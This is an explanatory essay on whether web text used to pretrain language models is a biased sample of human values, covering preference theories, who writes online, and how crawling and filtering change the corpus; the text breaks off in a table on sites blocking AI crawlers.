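# Whether web training data is a biased sample of human values

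## What is being sampled, and which record of people's values it should match

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a body of text, mostly from the web, that can run to trillions of words. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2008. People wrote most of this text, so the corpus could be a record of what humanity values, and the model could have absorbed those values. Testing this is a sampling problem that requires deciding whose values the corpus should match and which record of those values to compare it with.

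### How a model learns from text

A model begins as a network whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, start at random values. Training then goes roughly like this:

1. The training program takes a passage from the corpus and feeds the network the opening.
2. The network gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).
3. The program looks up the token that the author really wrote, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made this token more probable.
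4. It moves on and repeats this across the whole corpus.

Over the run, this pushes down the model's average surprise per token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it, given all the tokens before it. $L$ is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose writers finish a certain sentence about divorce with approval 70% of the time. A model that had learned perfectly, given only the start of that sentence, would give approval a probability of 0.7. Pretraining therefore estimates how text continues in this corpus. The formula has no term for whether the writers meant what they wrote, or for how many people who wrote nothing would agree.

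Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on example answers, on comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two answers, and on rewards for answers that pass some check. This can move the model's answers away from the frequencies in the corpus, so a finding about the corpus may not hold for the assistant.

Still, there are decent reasons to look at the corpus for human values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that by imitating human text, models learn the roles that words play, and so approximate the meaning of many value words, such as "honest" or "helpful". The corpus's size also impresses people, though size alone doesn't make it representative. Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, recall that OpenAI's chief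 executive, Sam Altman, compared the models' capabilities to a "median human", and object that most of the training text comes from the English-speaking West.

### When a sample is biased

A sample is biased when its make-up differs systematically from that of the target population, which here means the people whose values it should represent. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove this error. Calling a corpus "biased" has no definite meaning unless the population and the quantity to estimate are specified.

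In a hypothetical group of ten people, two approve of some practice and write nine web pages each about it. The other eight disapprove and write one page each. Everyone is sincere. Of the resulting 26 pages, 18 (69%) are favourable, although only 20% of the people approve. Collecting ten times as many pages from the same people, at the same rates, would still give 69%.

The general case takes one line of algebra. Let $w_i$ be the number of pages that person $i$ has in the corpus, $t_i$ the share of those pages that favour the practice, and $v_i$ the person's actual value, on whatever record of values the tester has chosen. A bar marks the average over the population. Then:

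$$\frac{\sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i} - \bar v \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,t)}{\bar w} \;+\; (\bar t - \bar v)$$

The left side is the error of the corpus. The covariance term is the part of that error caused by who writes and whose pages survive collection. It is zero when people on both sides of the question have the same average number of pages. The remaining term is the gap between what people write and what they value, and it would exist even if everyone on Earth wrote exactly one page. For people who write nothing, $t_i$ has to stand for what they would have written, which nobody can observe. Most public argument about web data concerns the covariance term, but the remaining term is at least as troublesome because $v_i$ has no agreed definition.

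The choice of what to measure matters as much as the choice of population. Benkler and colleagues had an older model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 2022, answer as people of eight nationalities, six ages and two sexes. They scored the answers on a scale from traditional to secular values and compared the scores with those of real respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. For Nigeria, the model's typical error was 0.31 points, the second lowest of the eight countries, but its answers explained only 1% of the variation among Nigerian groups. For the Czech Republic, the error was 1.78 points, the second highest, but the answers explained 57% of the variation. The model therefore did better on Nigeria at matching the national level, and better on the Czech Republic at showing which groups are more secular than others.

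### Five records of one reader

A woman might read celebrity gossip every day and wish she did not. At least five records of her values exist or could exist.

| Record | Where it ends up | What it holds about her |
|---|---|---|
| What she writes | Public web pages, and so perhaps the corpus | One hotel review, and one comment complaining that her newspaper covers too many divorces |
| What she searches for | A search company's logs | Actors' names most lunchtimes; once, late at night, how to stop reading gossip |
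| What she clicks on | Publishers' and platforms' logs | Gossip, about forty minutes a day |
| What she says she approves of | Survey files | Gossip is a waste of time, and she would like to read more about politics |
| What she would approve of after reflection | Nowhere | Perhaps less gossip, perhaps the same amount without the guilt |

Her writing is the only thing she adds to the corpus directly, and it is a small and somewhat misleading record of her. Her clicks affect the corpus indirectly, because other people write so many gossip stories when readers like her keep opening them. Two researchers could therefore both say they had measured the corpus, though one who counted the topics of pages would pick up some effect of her clicks, while one who counted opinions about gossip would pick up her one complaint.

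Searches and clicks also differ as records of people's values. To search, a person has to think of something and type it, whereas clicking only requires responding to what an editor or a ranking program has shown them. People also look up what they fear, so a search for a subject need not express approval of it.

### What people choose

Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices revealed preferences. John Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) explains the appeal. Earlier writers such as Jevons had treated utility as happiness, which a person can find only by looking inward, whereas preferences show in behaviour that anybody can observe. Choosing also means giving something up. Our reader gives up forty minutes a day for gossip, but she can tell an interviewer that she prefers politics without any such sacrifice.

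The idea passed into machine learning more or less whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how designers of recommender systems, the programs that pick the next story or video, commonly presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding. The standard formula does allow for slips:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

A person is more likely to choose $c$ when its expected utility $U$ is higher, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. She chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and comes closer to always choosing the best option as $\beta$ grows.

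When the reader is offered a gossip story and a political one, she opens the gossip story nine times in ten. If $\beta = 1$, gossip must be worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ units more to her than politics. But the model predicts the same clicks if $\beta = -1$, so that she tends to pick what she values less, and gossip is worth 2.2 units *less* to her than politics. This second interpretation is close to what she says about herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a rule of preferring the simpler explanation cannot exclude interpretations in which people act against their own preferences. The analyst therefore needs an assumption from outside the click data about when people choose well.

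Harsanyi sympathized with the economists' approach but did not think that choices always show what people really prefer. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he falsely believes it works, when A is the best treatment. We can observe Ron's choice, but it mostly reflects his mistake. A corpus that matched people's choices exactly would also reproduce their mistakes.

A defender of revealed preference can reply that analysts who correct other people's choices will tend to correct them towards their own. This is a serious worry, and it applies to every standard below that departs from behaviour.

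### What people say

The obvious alternative is to ask people about their values. The World Values Survey is the usual reference, and *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) describes its seventh wave. Between 2017 and 2022, interviewers questioned people in 66 countries, using stratified random sampling, which divides a population into groups and draws people at random from each. The questionnaire has 49 items on trust and membership of organisations, 45 on social attitudes and stereotypes, 23 on ethical norms, and many more. In one item, respondents say whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful.

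Such a survey is useful to a tester mainly because it greatly reduces the covariance term. It includes people who have never written a web page, and it gives someone who posts two hundred comments a week the same weight as someone who posts none. Respondents also say directly what they approve of, whereas researchers have to infer approval from clicks.

The main objection is social desirability bias, respondents' tendency to give answers they expect others to approve of. Some of this is deliberate, and some is self-deception. Harsanyi describes people who pretend to have preferences they think fashionable or sophisticated, and who may eventually convince themselves. He called these preferences spurious and refused to count them. Because the distortion depends on local opinion, it can run in opposite directions in two countries, and a comparison between them then contains both errors.

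Researchers can measure some deliberate misreporting with a list experiment, which splits respondents at random into two groups. People in the first group see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in the second see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted to it. If only 25% agree when an interviewer asks directly, the 15-point gap is an estimate of the bias. The method tests one statement at a time, needs large groups, and doesn't detect self-deception.

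In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton cautions that instruments for sampling preferences tend to change the preferences people express, as does merely thinking about one's preferences. This caution applies to every questionnaire, so our reader may have had no view on gossip until the interviewer asked.

A developer may not want a model to match even an accurate survey of people's values. Zhou and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to five models, all now old, including GPT-4, Llama-3 and BLOOM. They compared the answers with those of WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and used three of the models, GPT-4, BLOOM and Qwen, to judge whether each answer violated a human rights charter. The models that were further from WEIRD opinion were 2% to 4% more likely to give violating answers, mostly on gender and equality. The effect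 is small and uncertain, because people who checked the judging method found it right 91% of the time. Whatever the size of the effect, matching people's values can conflict with protecting human rights, because many people sincerely hold views that such charters reject. A corpus that recorded those views faithfully would be an unbiased sample of stated values but a poor guide to equal treatment.

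### What people would endorse on reflection

Two of the reader's own attitudes conflict. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper, covered in lecture notes from Pomona College, gave philosophers the standard vocabulary for this. Her desire to read gossip is a first-order desire, and her wish not to have that desire is a second-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about a narrower kind, the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to act on it, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

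Frankfurt then contrasted an unwilling addict, who wants not to act on his craving but does anyway, with an addict he called a wanton, who has never considered which of his desires he should act on. Our reader is a mild case of the unwilling addict. A man might read the same stories for the same forty minutes without ever giving it any thought. His click log would be identical to hers, so if endorsement matters at all, clicks alone cannot be the whole record of people's values.

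The second-order attitude isn't necessarily the truer one. The Pomona notes end with questions for students, two of which are good objections. The first is why we should stop at the second order, when people can also have wishes about those wishes. The second is whether a person might sometimes be freer acting on the first-order desire. If the reader got her contempt for gossip from snobbish parents, her pleasure in gossip could be more her own than her shame.

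Harsanyi tried to settle such cases by distinguishing a person's actual preferences, which appear in her choices and statements, from her informed preferences, which she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He argued that welfare economics and ethics should count the informed ones. This works well for Ron and his pneumonia. It works less well for the gossip reader, who knows exactly what is in the stories but lacks the will to stop. For cases like hers, Harsanyi relied on careful deliberation. In his view, if a drug addict decides after reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and seems serious, that is his real preference, whatever he does next.

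He conceded that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, but his sign of seriousness, the addict's willingness to seek medical help, was observable. Web users leave smaller signs of the same kind. A reader who installs a program that blocks gossip sites, or cancels a newsletter she always opens, leaves evidence of what she wants to want. Such evidence is rarer than clicks and comes only from people who know the tools exist, but it is about the best behavioural evidence of endorsement a tester could find.

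Railton's more exact version imagines A+, who is an actual person A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and no faults of practical reasoning. It asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself. A+ wants no more information, for instance, because he already has it all. In Railton's example, Lonnie is ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk will make him worse, and that clear liquids will help. So he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. For Railton, the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, which the imaginary advisor only detects.

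Loeb (1995) called views of this family "enormously popular", but they also attracted heavy criticism. Rosati (1995) grouped them as "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and Norlin's (1995) review of her article sets out two objections. First, the advisor may care about things that the actual person does not. Fully understanding a life of sympathy with others takes empathy, and someone without empathy has no evident reason to care what her empathetic double recommends. Second, the advisor may not be a coherent being. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of cultivated obtuseness from the inside, the advisor would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer one of them. Norlin thinks Rosati shows this to be puzzling rather than impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to accounts that demand *full* information, and not to those that ask what a person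 would want if she knew all that she is capable of knowing.

Norlin's weaker version is the one that matters for measurement, because researchers can't interview A+ but can give a few hundred ordinary people time, accurate information and a calm room, and then ask them again.

The debate continues. Zhuang, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025), argues that the account struggles to meet all its own goals for things that are good for a person in themselves. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises the worry that there are many ways of idealising a person, and that none has authority over her unless she grants it. On that view, whoever designs the calm room, picks the briefing papers and decides how long people talk has already made a choice about values. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's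 own reasoning leads to happiness rather than preference as the standard, partly because preferences that arise from concern for other people count those people's welfare more than once.

### Whether preferences are the right standard at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the shared premise of these standards. They point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. In each sense, a preference only orders the options and leaves out why one comes first. People build their preferences out of reasons and values, often on the spot. The reader values knowing what other people are up to, being an informed citizen, and having something to talk about with her sister. Her daily ratio of gossip to politics depends on these values and on how tired she is that evening. You cannot tell from the ratio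 alone what she would want if, say, her sister moved abroad.

They also argue that some values have no common scale. A person choosing between political freedom in poverty and material security under a dictatorship may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. Clicks and surveys both lend themselves to a single score per person, which cannot record such gaps. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the same critique and adds that current methods of fine-tuning models on preferences treat those preferences as uniform across people and fixed over time.

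Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, rather than preferences. Everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on these standards. If they are right, a corpus needs enough varied and competent use of words like "fair", "cruel" and "helpful" for a model to learn what they mean, but it no longer needs to work as a poll. A very lopsided corpus might be enough, much as someone can learn what "heresy" means from books written only by the orthodox. It would fail where whole communities use a value word in ways that the text never shows.

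This seems stronger than plain preference matching as a theory of what AI should aim at, but it is incomplete as a standard for testing a corpus. Its proponents say they offer a research agenda rather than a decisive case. Someone still has to find out which standards people would agree to by asking them, watching them, or getting them to deliberate, so the older records are still needed as evidence.

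### What a tester has to write down first

Measurement can't settle which of these standards to use, because each standard determines what the measurement is for. A tester therefore has to choose one and put the choice in writing before looking at any data. For example, the tester might specify that the target population is adults in the 66 countries of the survey's seventh wave, the quantity is the share who think that most people can be trusted, and the record is what people say when asked. Each adult and each page would count once, and a gap of more than five points would count as a skew. Changing any of these choices may change the verdict.

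Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose the tester compares a topic's share of the news pages in the corpus with the share of all news reading that goes, or should go, to that topic.

| | Celebrity gossip | Local politics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of news pages in the corpus | 30% | 12% |
| Share of what people click on | 31% | 4% |
| Share that people say they want | 8% | 13% |
| Share that they want after a weekend of briefing and discussion | 15% | 12% |

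The same pages can be correctly described as biased in different ways, depending on which record of people's values they are compared with. Compared with what people click on, the corpus has almost exactly the right amount of gossip but three times too much local politics. If the standard is what people say they want, there is nearly four times too much gossip, and the amount of local politics is right. After deliberation, people accept somewhat more gossip than they first said they wanted, but the corpus still has twice as much as they want.

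A match can also mislead, because the error in the algebra above has two parts that may have opposite signs. If writers favour a practice more than the public does, but people of every opinion play down their approval of it when they write, the two errors can cancel, and the total looks unbiased until one of them changes. A tester who names both the population and the record in advance can look for the two parts separately. A tester who picks the record afterwards, with three standards and a few hundred topics to choose from, can always find some combinations that show a skew and others that show a match.

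## Who writes the text on the web

The best way to measure the covariance part of a corpus's error, the part caused by who writes, is to sample people first and then look for their text. A sample that starts from the text leaves out everyone who has written nothing.

### People with no internet access

Some people cannot write for the web because they are offline. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion remain offline. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The share is 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas, and 79% among men and 74% among women.

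The offline share limits how much damage this can do. Let $u$ be the share of the population that is offline, and let $p_{\text{on}}$ and $p_{\text{off}}$ be the shares of online and offline people who hold some view. A sample of online people alone then has this error:

$$p_{\text{on}} - \left[(1-u)\,p_{\text{on}} + u\,p_{\text{off}}\right] = u\,(p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}})$$

Suppose the view is 20 points more common among people who are online than among people who are offline. The error is then 4.8 points worldwide, where $u$ is 0.24, and 13.6 points across low-income countries, where $u$ is 0.68. Missing the offline population therefore moderately distorts a world average and seriously distorts any claim about the poorest countries. A tester can estimate the gap in views from a face-to-face survey that also records internet use.

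This calculation assumes that everyone online writes the same amount, which is far from true. TV Technology's *ITU* (2025) reports that in the previous year's edition of the same figures, content-creation skills lagged behind basic skills even among internet users. Data is also expensive relative to income in the least developed countries, where the median mobile data package costs 6.1% of average income. Many people who can afford to read a page on a phone probably don't write many.

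### Languages with little text

Estimates of each language's share of the web differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, puts English at 20% of web pages, barely ahead of Chinese at 19%. Part of the difference arises because W3Techs counts websites and OBDILCI counts pages, and a single website can hold millions of pages in a dozen languages. The choice of sites also matters. In OBDILCI's figures, Bengali's share falls from 1.48% of all pages to 0.33% on the million most visited sites, while German's rises from 2.15% to 6.93%.

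A tester should therefore use the language counts of the corpus itself. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is over-represented in its archive, and in December 2024 it started a project to get help from speakers of other languages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each have less than 0.1% of the pages in the archive's August 2026 crawl. The 1.7 billion in the title is a rough number, because Keenable found speaker counts for only seven of the 122 languages.

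Language is also an imperfect guide to who is missing from the corpus. A Yoruba speaker in Lagos may write all her reviews in English, so she is in the corpus even though hardly any Yoruba text is. But people who write in a second language tend to have had more schooling than their neighbours, so those who write in English are a biased sample of Yoruba speakers. Web addresses help only a little, because Common Crawl can assign country endings such as .ng to a continent but can't do this for .com or .net.

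The Common Crawl Foundation says its dataset should be "representative of the open web" (Skrenta, 2026, *Q2 2026 Update*). That is a sensible aim for an archive, but it concerns a population of pages, so even a crawl that achieved it perfectly would give the most weight to whoever publishes most.

### Where the 97% figure comes from

Most people online mainly read. The best-known figure on this is that 10% of users produce about 97% of political tweets. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel used it in a July 2025 article, archived as News Sniffer's *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?*, to present *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, a 2024 review he wrote with Claire Robertson and Kareena del Rosario. The review's abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic*, argues that norms on social media are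 often more extreme than norms offline. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* restates the figure as "over 90% of political content online", without naming a platform, country or year.

The measurement is narrower. For *National Politics on Twitter*, Pew Research Center surveyed a random sample of US adults, found 2,427 with public Twitter accounts, and collected the more than 1.1 million tweets they posted between June 2018 and June 2019. A classifier identified the 13% that mentioned national politics, and 10% of the users had written 97% of those tweets.

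Each member of that tenth therefore has

$$\frac{0.97/0.10}{0.03/0.90} \approx 291$$

times the weight of each other user. This compares two averages. The contrast with a typical user is even starker, because, as Pew Research Center also found, the median user never tweeted about national politics at all.

Three features of the study limit what a tester can do with the 291 figure. A tenth of the sample is only about 240 people, so a few unusually busy accounts could shift the results. The tweets are also more than seven years old. The most serious problem for anyone interested in values is Pew's definition of politics. A tweet counted if it mentioned a national politician, party or institution, or an act such as voting. A tweet that argued abortion is wrong without mentioning any of these did not count, so the figure excludes much of the moral argument on the platform.

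The concentration of authorship also depends heavily on the subject. Pew found that prolific political tweeters, 6% of users, wrote 73% of political tweets but 20% of all tweets. On average, each of them wrote about 42 times as many political tweets as another user, and about 4 times as many tweets overall. *New Data From Pew Research on Adult Users of Twitter* (Price, 2019) cites an earlier Pew finding that a small minority of users wrote 80% of all tweets. But the minority changes with the topic. People aged 65 and over wrote 10% of all tweets and 33% of political ones, while those aged 18 to 29 wrote 20% of all tweets and 4% of political ones. A tester therefore can't assume that a corpus's passages about religion or divorce come from the same mix of people as the whole corpus.

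43% of the users tweeted fewer than five times in the year, and together they wrote less than 1% of the tweets. Similarly, about 70% of US social media users said they never or rarely posted about political and social issues, according to a Pew poll from just before the 2020 election cited by AEI, an American think tank.

### From shares of authors to shares of text

Concentration biases a sample only when the busy writers' views differ from everyone else's. To work out by how much, divide the population into groups. Let $n_g$ be the number of people in group $g$, $r_g$ their average output per head, and $h_g$ the share of the group that holds the view in question. If people write what they think, and if output within a group doesn't depend on the view, then the view's share of the text is:

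$$S = \frac{\sum_g n_g\, r_g\, h_g}{\sum_g n_g\, r_g}$$

Suppose 60% of the most active tenth of users, who write 97% of the text, hold a view that only 20% of other users hold. Then 24% of all users hold the view ($0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.20$), but they write 59% of the text ($0.97 \times 0.60 + 0.03 \times 0.20$).

Pew's data allow a more realistic version, because its survey also asked people what they thought of Donald Trump, who was then in his first term as president. The last row of this table shows what remains after subtraction.

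| Opinion of Trump | US public | Twitter users | All tweets | Tweets on national politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove | 48% | 55% | 80% | 72% |
| Strongly approve | 29% | 15% | 11% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 23% | 30% | 9% | 3% |

Strong disapprovers were more likely than others to be on Twitter, and those who were on it also wrote more. Strong approvers were only half as common on Twitter as in the public, but they wrote so much about politics that they produced 25% of the political tweets, close to their share of the public. People with milder opinions were nearly a quarter of the public but wrote 3% of the political tweets, so a strong disapprover in the general population had more than eleven times the weight of a person with milder opinions.

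Suppose 80% of strong disapprovers of Trump, 10% of strong approvers and 40% of everyone else hold some opinion. Then 50.5% of the public holds it. If the people who tweet are typical of their groups, people who hold it wrote 61% of the political tweets and 69% of all tweets. These percentages count tweets by author. Pew did not classify whether the tweets expressed any view of Trump or his policies, and a strong disapprover's tweet may well be about something unrelated.

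Two of the study's figures are easy to confuse because both are 97%. The busiest tenth of users wrote 97% of the political tweets. Strong disapprovers and strong approvers together also wrote 97%, but they make up 70% of users.

One way to correct for this is to reweight the text so that each group's tweets count in proportion to its share of the public, as pollsters routinely do with survey answers. This works only if the people who write resemble the silent members of their own group, and Pew found that they don't always. Among Republicans who tweeted about national politics, 51% gave Democrats a "very cold" rating, compared with about a third of Republicans on Twitter who didn't tweet about it. Pew's breakdown of users implies that only about a quarter of Republicans on Twitter were political tweeters, so the figure for all Republicans on Twitter should be about 37%. Reweighting the political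 tweets by party would still give about 51% for Republicans. On the wider web, reweighting is seldom even possible, because most pages don't show their author's party, age or country.

### What silent people would have written

Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, call the difference between those who write and those who read the production–consumption gap, and describe it as a consistent finding across time, platforms and cultures. Their paper is a review and an argument, and adds no new percentages to Pew's. Iyer (2025) explains in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* that visible posts can mislead observers about which way the majority leans and how spread out opinions are. Pew's table, with its missing middle, fits the second point.

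They also argue that people who keep seeing a political stance presented as normal may start to adopt it, even if it was rare to begin with. Ranking by engagement can speed this up. If they are right and a tester finds that the corpus matches the public, the match might exist only because the public has moved towards its most vocal members.

The general formula for a corpus's error includes a term for what silent people would write, and researchers can partly observe this through experiments. idw, a German science news service, summarises one such experiment by Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), which studied participation in online political discussions. The most prolific participants tended to be men with a strong interest in politics. Paying people to comment brought in a wider range of participants but reduced inequality in participation only moderately, and appeals to good norms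 did little. Since payment gets some silent people to write, a tester could compare their comments with those of the usual authors, but this would not show what people who stay silent even when paid would write.

### Toxic comments and the number of people behind them

People most often draw conclusions about humanity from what they read online when the text is hostile. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) tested those conclusions in three studies with 1,090 US adults, reported in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. Participants guessed what share of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess was about 43% (41.5% in the paper's main table), but the actual figure was 3.1%.

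The 3.1% comes from a 2023 study of Reddit by Kumar, Hancock and others. It scored comments with Perspective, a Google program that estimates how many people out of ten would find a comment toxic. (Some captions in Lee and colleagues' paper credit the data to a 2018 study by a different Kumar, so the text and the table are the safer guide.)

A comment counted as toxic only if at least nine in ten people would consider it toxic. When Lee and colleagues loosened that threshold to eight in ten, the share of accounts that had posted a toxic comment rose to 13.9%. At five in ten it was 33.1%, which made the average guess only about 8 points too high. The claim that 3% of users are toxic therefore depends a lot on the threshold. But the strict definition can't explain the whole overestimate. In the second study, participants sorted 20 real comments into toxic and non-toxic with high accuracy, and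 they still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted a toxic one.

The same 3.1% of accounts wrote 33.3% of all the content on Reddit, which gives each of them, on average, nearly 16 times the weight of another account. Part of this gap arises because accounts that comment more have more chances to be classed as toxic. If every comment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being severely toxic, an account with 20 comments would have a 2% chance of joining the toxic group, and an account with 3,000 comments would have a 95% chance. Heavy users would be overrepresented in the group even if they were no ruder than anyone else. The 33.3% figure is good evidence that a few accounts write a great deal, but weaker evidence that hostile people are especially talkative.

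Participants in the first study guessed that toxic accounts produced 38% of all content, which was close to the true figure, but they badly misjudged how many people were behind those accounts. People who use a corpus can easily make the same mistake, because a corpus rarely includes a reliable count of its authors.

### Authors who do not speak for themselves

So far every author has been a person with views. Much web text comes from firms, whose pages exist to sell something or to rank well in search results. A copywriter who calls forty hotels "welcoming" in one week has not visited them. In the weighting formula such text has a large output and no members of the target population behind it. If $m$ is its share of the pages on some subject, $S_c$ the share of it that favours a view, and $S_p$ the same share for pages that people write on their own behalf, then the corpus shows:

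$$S = (1-m)\,S_p + m\,S_c$$

Suppose lenders and their advertisers publish 40% of the pages about payday loans, and 95% of those pages are favourable. Ordinary people publish the rest, and only 20% of theirs are favourable. Half of all the pages are then favourable. The disagreement is mostly between lenders and borrowers, but a reader would think opinion was evenly divided.

State media work in a similar way, but a government can also have hundreds of outlets carry one article, so a single office's decision produces hundreds of pages. Removing exact duplicates helps, but lightly reworded versions may survive. Small groups can do something like this without a government. University of Bath researchers traced talk of mass deportations in the UK from a handful of fringe far-right accounts in November 2024 into party politics. They caution that social media data alone can't establish cause and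 effect.

Machine-written pages are harder to count, because nobody labels them reliably. An estimate normally comes from a detector, a program that guesses whether a model wrote a text, and the detector's mistakes can change the answer a lot. If it flags a share $q$ of pages, catches a share $s$ of the machine-written ones, and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the human ones, the true share is:

$$m = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

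An estimate of how much web text is machine-written is close to useless without both of the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 30% of pages. If it catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, the true share is 29%. If it wrongly flags 15% of human text instead, the true share is 20%. If it wrongly flags 5% but catches only 60% of machine text, because newer models write differently, the true share is 45%. Readers also need to know whether the estimate covers new pages or all existing pages, and whether it counts a page that a person wrote and a model tidied up as machine-written. Those edited pages matter for values because the person may sincerely hold every opinion on the page. When a model writes a whole page without drawing on anyone's opinion, the page adds an earlier model's habits to the corpus, including whatever its post-training added.

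### How far the social media evidence applies to a corpus

Pew, Lee and colleagues, and Oswald and colleagues all studied social media, but Common Crawl largely omits pages that require a login, including much of Facebook and X. The figure of 291 therefore doesn't apply directly to a pretraining corpus. Some social media text still gets in, for instance when journalists quote it, and they are probably more likely to quote people who post constantly.

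Other people wrote most of the open web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) mentions blog posts, digitised books and Wikipedia alongside social media comments as the text that made very large corpora possible. Writing a book or a long encyclopaedia article takes more time and education than writing a tweet, so there is good reason to expect that a small group writes a disproportionate share of that text too. The degree of concentration, and the direction in which it skews any particular view, could be quite different from those for tweets.

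A researcher could adapt Pew's design to measure how many web pages each person writes. The study would ask a random sample of adults about their values and have them list the public pages they have written, including reviews and forum posts. The researcher would then look up those addresses in Common Crawl's index. This would directly count each person's pages before filtering, which removes more text from some authors than from others. People will forget some pages and hide others. The study would also need a very large sample, or one that oversamples heavy writers, because if one adult in a thousand writes most of the open web, a sample the size of Pew's would contain only two or three of them.

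## What crawlers collect and what filters keep

Publishing a page does not put it in a pretraining corpus. Suppose a retired nurse writes a blog post about caring for her dying husband. Before a model can learn from it, the post has to get through about seven steps, whose order varies between corpora:

1. A crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, has to find the post, mostly by following links. Each of Common Crawl's crawls covers only a fraction of the web.
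2. The site that hosts her blog has to let the crawler in.
3. Software extracts the text and drops menus, code and images.
4. Deduplication removes all but one copy of the same text.
5. A language detector guesses the language, and developers of an English corpus discard everything else.
6. Simple rules reject pages that are very short, repeat themselves or contain too many words from a blocklist.
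7. A quality classifier, usually a small model, scores the page, and the developer keeps the pages with the highest scores.

Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) reported in *Essential-Web v1.0* how many pages were left at several of these points. Their English corpus of 24 trillion tokens comes from 101 of the crawls that Common Crawl ran between 2013 and 2024.

| Step | Pages left (billions) | Share removed at this step |
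|---|---|---|
| Pages in the 101 crawls | 248.4 | |
| Remove exact copies within each crawl | 168.7 | 32.1% |
| Remove exact copies across all crawls | 91.7 | 45.6% |
| Remove near-copies within each crawl | 70.5 | 23.1% |
| Remove pages not in English | 34.8 | 50.8% |
| Apply rules about length, repetition and blocked words | 23.6 | 32.1% |

Losing 90.5% of the pages sounds alarming, but it isn't evidence of bias in itself. A step changes the balance of opinion only if it keeps favourable and unfavourable pages at different rates. Let $S$ be the favourable share of the pages on some question before filtering and $S'$ the share afterwards. If step $j$ keeps a fraction $a_j$ of the favourable pages that reach it and $b_j$ of the unfavourable ones, then:

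$$\frac{S'}{1-S'} = \frac{S}{1-S} \times \prod_j \frac{a_j}{b_j}$$

A step that deletes nine pages in ten at random has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the share of favourable pages. But small differences can add up over several steps. If half the pages are favourable at the start, and each of five steps keeps favourable pages at 90% of the rate for unfavourable ones, the favourable share falls to 37%.

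### Sites that refuse crawlers

A site's owner can refuse a crawler through robots.txt, a small file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file.

Robots.txt files collected from the million most visited websites in September 2025 show that 10.6% of the sites completely blocked GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, and 9.5% completely blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Popular sites blocked GPTBot more often, including 25.2% of the top thousand. More than 14% of news and politics sites blocked it, compared with only 4.0% of shopping sites.

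The differences among news outlets are much larger. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates for political leaning and accuracy.

| Rating of the outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
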